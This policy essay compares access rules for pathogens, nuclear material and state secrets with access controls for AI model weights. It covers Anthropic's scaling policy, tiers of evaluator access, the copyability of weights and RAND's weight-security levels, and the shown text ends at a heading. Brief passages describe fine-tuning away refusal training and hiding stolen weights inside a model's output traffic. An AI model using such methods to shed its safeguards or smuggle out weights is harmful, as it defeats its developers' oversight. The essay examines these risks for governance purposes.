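# Where Access Rules for Pathogens, Nuclear Material and Secrets Fail as Models for AI Access

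## How graded access works for pathogens, nuclear material and secrets, and why AI borrowed it

A graded-access regime sorts hazards into grades and sets who may have access to each grade and under what safeguards. Governments have long run such regimes for dangerous pathogens, nuclear material and state secrets. Since about 2023, AI companies and policy researchers have drawn on them to decide who may use, inspect or modify powerful AI models. The older regimes are an obvious model because they address a similar worry. Some AI models can help people build weapons or break into computers, but the same models are useful to scientists and security staff, so neither a ban nor unrestricted access looks like a good answer. Whether the older rules can work for AI depends on how much of their success came from the rules themselves and how much from the nature of viruses, plutonium and paper files.

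The older regimes do not all work the same way, and the differences are easiest to see from an applicant's position. American rules are a convenient example because they are the starting point for the best-known borrowing by an AI company.

### A microbiologist who wants to study anthrax

A microbiologist at an American university who wants to work with *Bacillus anthracis*, the bacterium that causes anthrax, faces two sets of rules. One is mainly meant to stop her from accidentally infecting herself and her colleagues, and the other mainly to keep the bacterium away from people who would use it as a weapon.

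The rules against accidents centre on biosafety levels, four sets of laboratory precautions that run from BSL-1 to BSL-4, each adding to the one below. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and National Institutes of Health define them in a joint manual, and the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) reproduces the definitions. BSL-1 is for well-understood organisms that do not regularly make healthy adults ill, and people work with them on an open bench. BSL-2 is for organisms that cause human disease and pose a moderate hazard. The laboratory restricts entry while work is going on, and staff do anything that might splash or create a fine spray inside a ventilated enclosure called a biosafety cabinet. BSL-3 is for organisms that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, and it requires specially engineered rooms.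 BSL-4 is for exotic agents that can spread through the air of a laboratory, often kill, and have no vaccine or treatment. Florida State University's *BSL-4* lists the viruses that cause Marburg disease and Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever as examples.

A biosafety level is assigned to a piece of work, so the same organism can call for different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration, as the trade magazine Lab Manager points out. Small diagnostic cultures of anthrax usually need BSL-2, while large batches, or work likely to put spores in the air, need BSL-3. The university and the microbiologist decide the level together after assessing the organism and the planned experiments. When data are limited, the rule is to start at a high level. Work with a close relative of a BSL-4 agent begins at BSL-4, and the laboratory may lower the level once it has enough information.

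None of this is law in the ordinary sense. The foreword to the CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes the manual as advisory, while recognising that some people use it as a regulation. It is enforced largely through grant funding, since some federal agencies require compliance from the researchers they fund. Privately funded research mostly falls outside federal policy. The Congressional Research Service found only one part of the American system that backs laboratory safety and security with legal penalties across institutions, which our microbiologist meets next.

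The anthrax bacterium is a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins that US law lets people possess, use or transfer only with registration and personal approval. The US health and agriculture departments jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which maintains the list of these agents and enforces its rules. A microbiologist cannot apply for permission on her own because her university has to register first, and only 230 US institutions had done so at the end of 2024.

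A unit of the FBI then runs a security risk assessment on the microbiologist, which is an electronic search of records. It looks for facts that make someone a "restricted person" under federal criminal law, such as a serious criminal record or unlawful presence in the United States. In 2024 the unit found 18 restricted persons, seven of them because of their immigration status, while the programme granted 4,210 approvals, a figure that counts renewals and people with approval at more than one institution. The search can establish that no disqualifying fact is on file, but it reveals little about whether the microbiologist is careful, stable or honest. For the most dangerous agents on the list, known as Tier 1, the university must also assess those qualities for as long as she has access.

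An institution must ask for authorisation before it transfers or imports a select agent such as her bacterium, and the recipient must hold a registration. In 2024 the programme approved 231 transfers, including 53 imports, and institutions completed 188. Once the bacterium is in her laboratory, the university must immediately report any theft, loss or release. Theft means taking the agent without authorisation, and loss means failing to account for it, whether or not anyone took it. Release covers both a worker's exposure and an escape past the primary containment barriers.

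Inspectors also carried out 196 inspections in 2024. If they find serious departures from the rules, the programme can put the institution on a corrective plan, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek fines. The programme did not suspend or revoke any registrations that year, but it passed 14 matters to the FBI.

The programme reports that, since it began in 2003, work with select agents in the laboratories it regulates has caused no deaths among laboratory workers and no reported illness or death among the general public. This is good evidence that registered laboratories can handle these organisms without disaster. It is much weaker evidence that the programme prevents deliberate misuse, because nobody can count the attackers deterred by the registration requirement, and the record would not include a person who obtained a pathogen outside the system.

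### A chemist and an analyst

Nuclear material is graded differently, chiefly by type and quantity. International guidelines put two kilograms or more of unirradiated plutonium in the top category and smaller amounts in lower ones. For uranium, the category also depends on enrichment, the share of the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. The category then determines the protections required, such as fences, armed guards, vaults, radiation detectors at the exits, and a rule that nobody works with the material alone. A chemist who wants to work at a plutonium plant also needs official approval, which at American weapons sites means a security clearance.

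Material accountancy, the practice of measuring and balancing stocks to reveal missing material, sets this regime apart. The operator divides the plant into areas, measures what enters and leaves each one, and takes stock at intervals to compare the result with the books. If the shortfall is larger than measurement error can explain, somebody has to find out why. In countries that have renounced nuclear weapons by treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the accounts and take their own measurements. The regime therefore does not depend entirely on having judged the chemist correctly, because if she steals material, the detectors at the door or the next stocktaking may still reveal the theft.

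Access to classified files depends far more heavily on judging people. In the United States, an official with the authority to classify decides how much harm disclosure could do to national security. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could cause damage, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. The document is marked with its grade so that every later reader knows how to treat it.

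The analyst then needs a security clearance, which is a government's finding that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. She can't apply on her own. An agency or contractor with a job for her has to sponsor her, and with few exceptions she has to be a citizen. She fills in a long questionnaire about her past addresses, foreign contacts, finances and drug use. Investigators check her answers, and an adjudicator weighs the results. This process goes well beyond the records search that the microbiologist went through. Heavy debts or close relatives in a hostile country aren't crimes, but they can keep an applicant from being cleared because someone could use them to pressure her.

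Even a person with a clearance may not read whatever she likes. Under the rule of need to know, the holder of a document must also decide that she needs it for her official work. A Top Secret clearance for a job on submarines does not give her access to files on informants abroad. For the most sensitive subjects, agencies set up compartments, each with its own list of approved readers. The clearance limits how damaging a secret she may see, and need to know limits how many secrets she could give away if the adjudicator was wrong to clear her.

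### What access to a model can mean

The meaning of "access" is less clear for an AI model than for a vial or a lump of metal. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights, the architecture and the computing hardware can run it. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and people send in prompts and receive answers. Most people use the best-known AI products this way. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. There are many arrangements between these two.

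The most careful descriptions of that middle ground come from work on outside evaluators, who test a company's models for dangerous abilities, often before release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and study the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning, but cannot see the model's internals. Grey-box access exposes some of those internals. The evaluator might see the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, or some of the signals that pass between its layers. She might also be able to fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. With white-box access, she can see and alter all of the model's internal states and redesign the objective used in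 fine-tuning.

Deeper access to a model allows better tests but also creates more risk. Sampling answers covers only a small part of what a model might do, while fine-tuning can reveal a dangerous ability that ordinary prompting misses. However, an evaluator with grey-box access may be able to work out trade secrets, such as the model's size, from the probabilities the model returns.

White-box work need not give the evaluator a copy of the weights, which complicates any comparison with laboratories. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer can offer it through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers, or can invite the evaluator on site. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same scale and places the ability to read and change the weights at its top step. The word "access" covers both studying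 the weights on someone else's machine and taking a copy away, although the two are different.

Depth of access also varies separately from the strength of safeguards, meaning the training to refuse harmful requests, the filters and the monitoring that limit what a model will do for its users. Charnock and colleagues include in black-box access a version of the model without refusal training, and the option to turn off the filters on prompts and answers. An evaluator with this access sees only text, as an ordinary customer does, but can get answers that the customer would not. Rules that graded access only by how far a person can see into a model would miss this difference.

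Biosafety levels grade how hazardous the work is, while black-box, grey-box and white-box grade what a person can see and do, so a complete regime for AI needs a rule that connects access to hazard. Charnock and colleagues sketch one for evaluators, with three levels, AL1 to AL3, that combine depth of access with the amount of background information. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update to an existing model, while white-box access and comprehensive information might suit a model that represents a large jump in capability. A greater hazard is therefore a reason to give evaluators more access, because a missed danger would do more harm. Evaluators also need enough time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5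 had about a week.

Work on AI access also borrows from the rules for protecting secrets. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The principles they adapt for evaluators include need to know, least privilege (giving a person no more access than the task requires) and access that expires after a set time.

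### How AI borrowed the levels

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, borrowed most explicitly. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments about catastrophic risk (Anthropic, 2023). The policy was organised around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company described as "modeled loosely after" the US biosafety levels.

ASL-1 was for systems that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for Anthropic's models at the time, which might provide some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be useful in practice. A model belonged in ASL-3 if access to it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs that it could replicate itself without human help. Anthropic had not yet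 defined ASL-4, but promised to settle the tests for it before training its first ASL-3 model.

Each defined level above the lowest came with two lists of measures, one for storing the weights and one for letting people use the model. At ASL-3, for instance, security had to be good enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and Anthropic could not release the model until experts had tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed. If Anthropic's ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet a level's requirements, it would pause.

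Anthropic borrowed more than the numbering from biosafety levels. Each level added measures to those of the level below. Anthropic meant "ASL-3" to refer primarily to a set of precautions, as "BSL-3" does, though it accepted "ASL-3 model" as a looser usage. Both systems also treated a hazard as dependent on the available defences. An organism is a candidate for BSL-4 partly because no vaccine or treatment exists, and Anthropic allowed for a model to drop a level if, for example, defences against biological attack improved.

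The scheme was attractive because it let a company keep building and selling models while committing in advance to heavier precautions for more dangerous ones. Anthropic said explicitly that it did not aim to prohibit the development of powerful models. Anthropic (2026) later recalled that it had also hoped to start a "race to the top" among AI companies and to influence legislation. This worked to a fair degree. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI governance research centre, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and the idea has influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union.

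Still, the biosafety manual was in one respect an odd model. It deals with laboratory accidents, but much of what Anthropic feared was theft and deliberate misuse, which the select agent rules cover in biology. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, as the manual is. Anthropic itself noted from the start that the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had yet built, whereas the highest biosafety levels are for pathogens that already exist.

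Over the next three years, the company dismantled much of its system of levels. In October 2024 it stopped using "ASL" for models and kept the term for groups of protections, with separate "capability thresholds" for when stronger protections were required. In March 2025 it withdrew its promise to define each level before reaching the one below, saying that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat steps. It activated its ASL-3 protections for the relevant models in May 2025 and rewrote the entire policy in February 2026.

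Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite, and only some concern the analogy. One was that the preset levels had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Another reason was competition, which would have been a problem even if the levels had been perfectly clear. The company doubted that it could meet the requirements of the higher levels alone, and it argued that the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while careless ones went on.

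The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026 keeps the ASLs as a label for the protections on existing models. For future models, the company has given up fixed lists of controls, which it found "overly rigid". It now asks what kind of argument a developer should be able to make that its models are safe, and against which attackers. The policy still has a table of capability thresholds, including help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, and the automation of research, and it recommends stronger protections as the danger grows. It also allows trusted users to be exempted from some of the filters.

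As the biosafety vocabulary has faded, Anthropic has adopted more of the vocabulary of secrecy. The plans it published alongside its policy in October 2024 included "multiple clearance levels" for employees, compartments for sensitive assets such as training techniques, and a requirement that more than one person approve access to the weights. The company also planned to assess outside partners' trustworthiness and the benefit of their proposed work before relaxing any safeguards. The July 2026 policy refers to "regular-clearance" staff and limits what they can read, much as an intelligence agency would. All of them may read the company's risk reports with minimal redactions, but the company has to give the complete text only to a group of at least 200 employees. Previously, everyone with regular clearance was supposed to get the complete version. Anthropic explained that some material had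 become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

### Five conditions

The microbiologist, the chemist and the analyst go through different procedures, but the procedures take certain things for granted about the item they protect and the people who want it. Put as premises, a graded-access regime works when:

1. The item stays where it is put, and its loss shows. Approving transfers is useful only if things do not move without a transfer, and a stocktaking is useful only if a theft leaves a gap.
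2. Using the item requires having it. A locked freezer protects the public from anthrax because nobody can infect anyone with a culture that remains inside.
3. Its hazard can be graded before work starts. The university has to choose a biosafety level before the microbiologist opens the vial, and the official has to mark the document before it circulates.
4. Permitted work can be told from forbidden work. A reviewer who reads a research plan, or an inspector who visits the laboratory, must be able to see whether what goes on there is what the institution has permission to do.
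5. The people are few enough to vet, belong to accountable institutions and fall under one jurisdiction. The select agent programme had 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024, all of them attached to registered institutions that it could inspect and punish.

The older regimes do not meet all five conditions perfectly. Classified information does not fully meet the condition that the item stays put and its loss is noticeable, because a secret is not a physical thing. If a clerk photographs a file and leaves it in place, the next inventory will find nothing missing. Agencies try to compensate by keeping the lists of readers short, recording who opens what, confining the most sensitive material to guarded rooms and threatening leakers with prison. Leaks still happen, and an agency may learn of one only when the secret appears in a newspaper.

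## Copying weights compared with moving physical material

The first condition has two parts: the item stays where its holder puts it, and a loss is noticeable. Plutonium meets both parts and a file of weights does not, and two terms from economics help explain why. A good is *rival* if one person having it prevents others from having it, and *excludable* if its owner can keep others from it. A kilogram of plutonium is both, since it can be in only one vault at a time and the vault can be locked, whereas a lighthouse beam is neither.

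Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, and the owner can keep others from using them only while every copy is guarded. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base much of their case for regulating AI chips on how chips differ from digital goods. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them easily and any number can use them at once, whereas a chip is a physical object that a seller can refuse to hand over.

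In a graded-access regime, locks and lists of approved people depend on excludability, while stocktaking depends on rivalry. An AI company can lock up its weights much as a plant locks up plutonium, but it cannot detect theft by stocktaking, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

### Eight missing kilograms

The chemist's plutonium plant keeps its accounts as a balance. DOE's *Material unaccounted for*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the formula, which in plain words is:

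unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The first three terms give the amount that should be in the plant, and the last is the amount staff measure. For sealed items that can be counted individually, such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. For powders and liquids, the difference is rarely zero because every measurement has some error and processing is messy.

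To decide how large a shortfall matters, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a "significant quantity", which it defines as roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA currently sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For low-enriched uranium, which a bomb-maker would have to enrich further, the threshold is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

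Suppose a plant that handles plutonium oxide powder starts the month with 120 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 35, so its books show 125. An employee smuggles out 8 kilograms, and the staff measure 117 at the next stocktaking. The shortfall is 120 + 40 − 35 − 117 = 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. If each of the four figures has an independent error of about half a kilogram, the combined error is the square root of 4 × 0.5², or 1 kilogram. A shortfall eight times that size is very unlikely to be a measurement error.

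Now suppose the employee works for an AI company that keeps three authorised copies of a model's weights, and she copies one of them onto a drive.

| | Plutonium plant (kilograms) | AI company (authorised copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 120 | 3 |
| Receipts | 40 | 0 |
| Shipments | 35 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 117 | 3 |
| Unaccounted for | 8 | 0 |

Every figure in the right-hand column is the same as it would have been without the theft. Counting more carefully would not help, because the theft changed the number of copies in the world, which the company can't count. The theft may still leave traces, such as an entry in an access log or a burst of network traffic. But if nobody recorded the copying or noticed the record, later stocktaking won't reveal the theft to the company, whereas the plant has another chance to notice missing material each time it takes stock.

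Nuclear material accounting is less reliable than the example suggests. Measurement error could conceal the thefts of someone who took half a kilogram a month, at least until the shortfalls added up. In a very large plant, the error alone can exceed the amount of material needed for a bomb, since one per cent of 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms. Plants therefore add seals, cameras and the detectors at the exits.

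Detecting a loss of nuclear material late can still be useful, because turning stolen material into a weapon takes time. The IAEA estimates that making finished bomb components takes seven to ten days from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxide, and one to three months from plutonium in spent fuel. It considers these times when planning how often to inspect. A person with stolen weights and suitable computers can start using the model the same day.

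### Thirteen minutes

Copying weights takes little labour, even for a large model. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2*). At one byte each, they fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits per second transfers them in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit per second, a speed that many households can buy, the transfer takes about 2.2 hours.

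Bigger models do not always take proportionately longer to copy, because developers can store each parameter in fewer bits. Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, puts the download at about 1.56 terabytes. Copying it takes 21 minutes at the faster speed, and the whole model fits on a portable drive.

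Training a model costs far more than copying it. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reports in *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026) that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of 671 billion parameters from the end of 2024, cost $5.57 million to train. This figure is low for a strong model, and it covers only the final training run, not the research that led up to it. At one byte per parameter, copying the model takes nine minutes at 10 gigabits per second. The copy costs about $60 at nine US cents per gigabyte, a common list price for sending data out of a commercial cloud. That is roughly one ninety-thousandth of the cost of the training run.

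Someone who steals 8 kilograms of plutonium also avoids the large cost of building a reactor and a plant to separate the plutonium from the reactor's fuel. But she has to steal again to get another 8 kilograms, and if she gives half to a friend, neither of them has a significant quantity. Someone who steals model weights can give copies to everyone she knows and still keep the full model.

### Releases and leaks

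Because weights are so easy to copy, nobody can take back a model once it has leaked. The best-known example is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved individually, but about a week later somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them without approval. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not find the copies on private machines. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest LLaMA model on laptops.

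In 2004 and early 2005, an American supplier sent several thousand laboratories in 18 countries test kits that mistakenly contained the influenza strain behind the 1957 pandemic. When a Canadian laboratory identified the strain, the World Health Organization asked all the recipients to destroy their samples, and within weeks nearly all of them confirmed that they had. This worked even though a virus can multiply, because the supplier had a list of recipients and the recipients had no wish to keep the samples. When model weights are posted on a public website, there is no list of everyone who has a copy, and the people who downloaded them want to keep them.

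Developers deliberately published most of the weights that circulate today. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes such a release as having "no undo button". People can download the weights, share them and alter them indefinitely. A licence that forbids certain uses is hard to enforce against someone the developer can't identify. People allegedly used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes that the licence prohibited.

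A developer also can't rely on its safeguards staying in place once others have copied the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples, for less than 20 US cents, undid a model's refusal training. Gomes notes, however, that the attack worked on a closed model whose owner let customers fine-tune it. Keeping the weights private therefore doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will hold, but the owner of a hosted model can withdraw the fine-tuning service or close the customer's account. If a published model has a weakness, the developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it.

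How much this matters depends on how good the published models are, and in late 2026 they are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, was 64 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. Several other flagship releases since 2024 lagged by roughly two to six months.

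Published weights put a time limit on access rules for closed models. If a company restricts its best model to vetted users and somebody else publishes equally capable weights four months later, the restriction has controlled that level of ability for four months, whereas governments have controlled plutonium for decades. The delay can still be valuable, since it gives software companies time to find and repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

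Companies may have had equally good models in private before the dates Raschka counts from, so open models probably trail unreleased ones by more than his figures show. A general index can also understate the gap in a particular dangerous skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a larger gap in cyberattack ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had earlier estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months overall, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. It warned against taking comfort from the gap, because the growing hacking ability of open models creates a risk it called "persistent and irreversible".

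### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer that can't control a model after release can still change what it releases. Moonshot did this with K3.1 Pro, which is Kimi K3 with much more training. As that training increased, the company found that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. According to the summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement partly to security material scattered through the general training data and partly to security exercises in a later stage, in which the model practised tasks and training reinforced its successes. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

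The company then compared the released model with a version it had trained without removing the security material. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task to gain the ability to run any code on the target with the usual defences switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the version with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks, the released model on 81% and the older K3 on 33.3%.

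Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from one model to the next. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The reduction was probably small because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skill as writing and repairing them, and Moonshot wanted to keep that skill. Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge is easier to separate from useful knowledge than it is in programming.

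The select agent rules for pathogens similarly exempt certain weakened strains of anthrax, including one that farmers have long used to vaccinate livestock, because those strains lack genes that make the bacterium deadly. People who want these safer strains therefore don't need to be vetted. But the vaccine strain is nearly harmless to healthy people, while a model that breaks into four out of five targets is still dangerous. Anyone with the K3.1 Pro weights can also try to train the model on the material that Moonshot left out.

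Moonshot defended releasing K3.1 Pro by comparing it with other models. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*), and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. A rival open-weight model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, so an attacker who wanted free hacking help already had a slightly better model.

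The comparison with other open models is the stronger half of this defence. The comparison with closed models leaves out that their owners can refuse requests, watch for abuse and shut accounts. An attacker may get less help from a better model that somebody is monitoring than from a slightly worse one that he runs on his own hardware. If every developer publishes whatever is three months behind the frontier, the hacking ability that anyone can download also rises as fast as that of the best closed models, without any developer breaking the rule.

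### Pathogens copy too

A good objection to all of this is that plutonium is the wrong comparison. Most of the access rules borrowed for AI come from biology, and bacteria copy themselves. One bacterium that divides every half hour could in principle become a trillion in 20 hours. If a microbiologist takes a drop from a flask of anthrax and grows it at home, an inventory check would not show that anything is missing.

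The US National Research Council drew the same conclusion in a 2009 report on select agents. It recommended against counting vials, except when an agent moves from one laboratory to another, because such counts are unreliable and give a false sense of security. Controlling who can reach the stocks was better, in its view. Several incidents support it:

- After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI traced the spores to a flask at an Army laboratory in Maryland and concluded that one of the laboratory's own scientists had sent them. A later scientific review found the genetic evidence less conclusive than the FBI had suggested. Either way, no inventory had revealed a theft.
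- In 2014 a government scientist clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, some of it still alive. By international agreement only two laboratories in the world may hold the virus, and this was not one of them.
- In 2015 the Defense Department learned that an Army site in Utah had for years been sending out anthrax that it believed it had killed. Live spores had gone to laboratories with no registration to hold them, and because the paperwork described the shipments as harmless, the system for approving transfers never came into play.

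The objection shows that access rules can be useful without material accountancy. Governments regulate pathogens without it, and the select agent programme relies mainly on registered buildings and approved people. If graded access fails for AI, the fact that weights can be copied cannot be the only reason.

Copying a pathogen takes more work and carries more risk than copying a file. A thief has to get physically close to the culture, needs equipment and some skill to keep it alive, and may infect herself. She also has to repeat much of this work, or ship something dangerous, for each person she supplies. Anyone with access to a file can copy it from another continent without understanding it, and every copy is identical. Stolen anthrax is a serious danger, but the thief cannot make it available to everyone with an internet connection.

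A published genetic sequence is more like a weight file than physical material is, because it is information. In 2018 Canadian researchers described building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order pieces of DNA for about $100,000. Anyone repeating this with a worse virus would still have to turn the sequence into a working virus. That takes expert laboratory work and usually a purchase from a DNA supplier, and many suppliers check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. These controls apply when someone tries to turn the sequence into physical material, while the sequence itself circulates freely.

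The comparison favours AI in one respect, because a model can't infect anyone, whereas a dropped vial of a contagious virus can start an outbreak. Somebody using a model to make a biological weapon still has to get the ingredients and do the laboratory work, and will face some existing controls in the process. There is much less protection of this kind against cyberattacks, because an attacker can use the model's output directly.

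### Files and designs

Classified files are the closest comparison to model weights, because a clerk can also copy them without removing the original. Agencies still keep many secrets for a long time, which suggests that their other precautions can prevent many leaks without an inventory of material. An AI company can take most of the same precautions itself, but it needs a government to threaten leakers with prison.

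The size of a model's weights gives the company an advantage over someone guarding a short secret, because a spy can memorise an informant's name but not a terabyte of data. However, a model can remain dangerous after newer ones have surpassed it. If it can help someone break into a hospital's computers, it can still do so until the hospital repairs its software. Many secrets, by contrast, lose their importance with time, as the date of an invasion does once the invasion has happened.

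Nuclear weapon designs are also information, and their basic principles have been public for decades. Yet home-made bombs have not spread, mainly because a weapon cannot explode without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's conversion times assume that whoever diverts the material has already made and tested all the non-nuclear parts of the weapon and has the necessary facilities ready. The agency therefore plans as if the bomb-maker already has the design, and relies on the material to delay her.

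Weights also need physical computing hardware to run. If that hardware were as hard to obtain as plutonium, stolen weights would be about as useful as a stolen bomb design, so their usefulness to a thief depends on how scarce the hardware is.

### The hardware that a copy needs

The hardware needed to run the largest open models is a real obstacle. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, for Kimi K3. 字母榜 estimates that the equipment costs around 30 million yuan, or about $4.2 million. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, estimates 17 million yuan, about $2.4 million, and a power draw of nearly 45 kilowatts, far beyond an ordinary household's supply. A lone hobbyist could not pay either sum, but a government or a large company could easily, and some criminal groups could too.

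Not everyone needs the largest model. The same outlet estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, needs 16 accelerators, at 3.76 million yuan, and GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Zhipu, needs only eight. Smaller models can run on a single desktop computer. According to 爱范儿, when DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, most people who ran "DeepSeek" at home were using much smaller models that the company had trained on R1's answers, a technique called distillation. Users can also compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, usually with some loss of quality.

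An attacker can rent accelerators from cloud companies by the hour instead of buying them. Many of these companies also host open-weight models and charge per word. This restores a partial checkpoint, since a host can see who its customers are and could refuse to serve some of them. But there are many hosts in many countries, and a customer refused by one can try another.

Smugglers also get around controls on the chips themselves. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia accelerators in about eight months. The US Justice Department broke it up in 2025. At the list prices 字母榜 gives, that is 4,400 to 5,900 chips, enough for roughly 70 to 90 installations of the size Moonshot recommends. A theft of material for 70 bombs would be the worst failure in the history of nuclear security, but the chip smuggling was a criminal case about export rules,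 because the same chips are sold openly to most of the world.

The biggest difference is that running copied weights keeps getting cheaper. The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium stays at 8 kilograms, but the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford University figures that Gomes cites. A model that needs a $4 million installation today may run on an ordinary office server in a few years, and people will still have the weights.

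The need for computing power therefore restores part of the physical barrier. For a while, it keeps people from running the strongest open models privately unless they have a lot of money or someone willing to host the model for them. The barrier is higher for training new models than for running existing ones, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues focus on industrial-scale computing. But needing computing power hinders someone with a stolen model less than needing plutonium hinders someone with a bomb design.

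### Guarding the original

Since a company can't recall a stolen copy and may never learn that one exists, nearly all the protection has to come before the theft. In 2024 the research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which identified 38 ways of stealing weights and set out five levels of security against them. Unlike biosafety levels, which rise with the danger of the work, RAND's levels rise with the ability of the thief. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop organised criminals and dishonest employees, level 4 the ordinary operations of the most capable intelligence agencies, and level 5 their top-priority operations.

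RAND thought a company would need government help to reach level 5. This leaves a gap in protection for the most valuable weights, because a state that badly wants a leading model would presumably make stealing it a priority. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections with criminals and terrorists in mind, and their aim is closest to that of level 3.

Much of RAND's advice is about controlling who can get the weights. It says a company should keep all its copies on a small number of closely watched systems, cut the number of people who can reach them, and restrict the routes by which data can leave. Limiting how fast data can leave makes theft much slower. If the machines that hold a one-terabyte model can send out only 10 megabits per second, copying it out takes more than nine days instead of 13 minutes, and at 1 megabit per second it takes about three months. Anthropic announced limits of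 this kind when it activated its ASL-3 protections. They are practical because text takes up little data, so a single machine can answer customers without a fast outgoing connection.

However, a popular service sends out a lot of text in total. Models produce text in tokens, which are fragments of words that take up about four bytes each, so a service that generates a trillion tokens a day sends out about four terabytes. A thief could hide pieces of the weights in that traffic by disguising them as answers, so the company has to check the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume.

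Security of this kind makes it harder to give researchers a copy of the weights. Each outside laboratory with its own copy is another site to defend, and the weights are only as secure as the weakest site. The alternative is the kind of white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe, which doesn't give outsiders a copy.

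## Using a model without possessing it

Evaluators who work on a developer's servers use a model without possessing it, and so do ordinary customers, who see far less of it. Hosted models therefore don't meet the second condition for graded access, that using an item requires possessing it. This makes access easier to control in some ways and harder in others. In June 2026 it also led to a legal dispute over whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as exporting the model.

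### Possession, use and output

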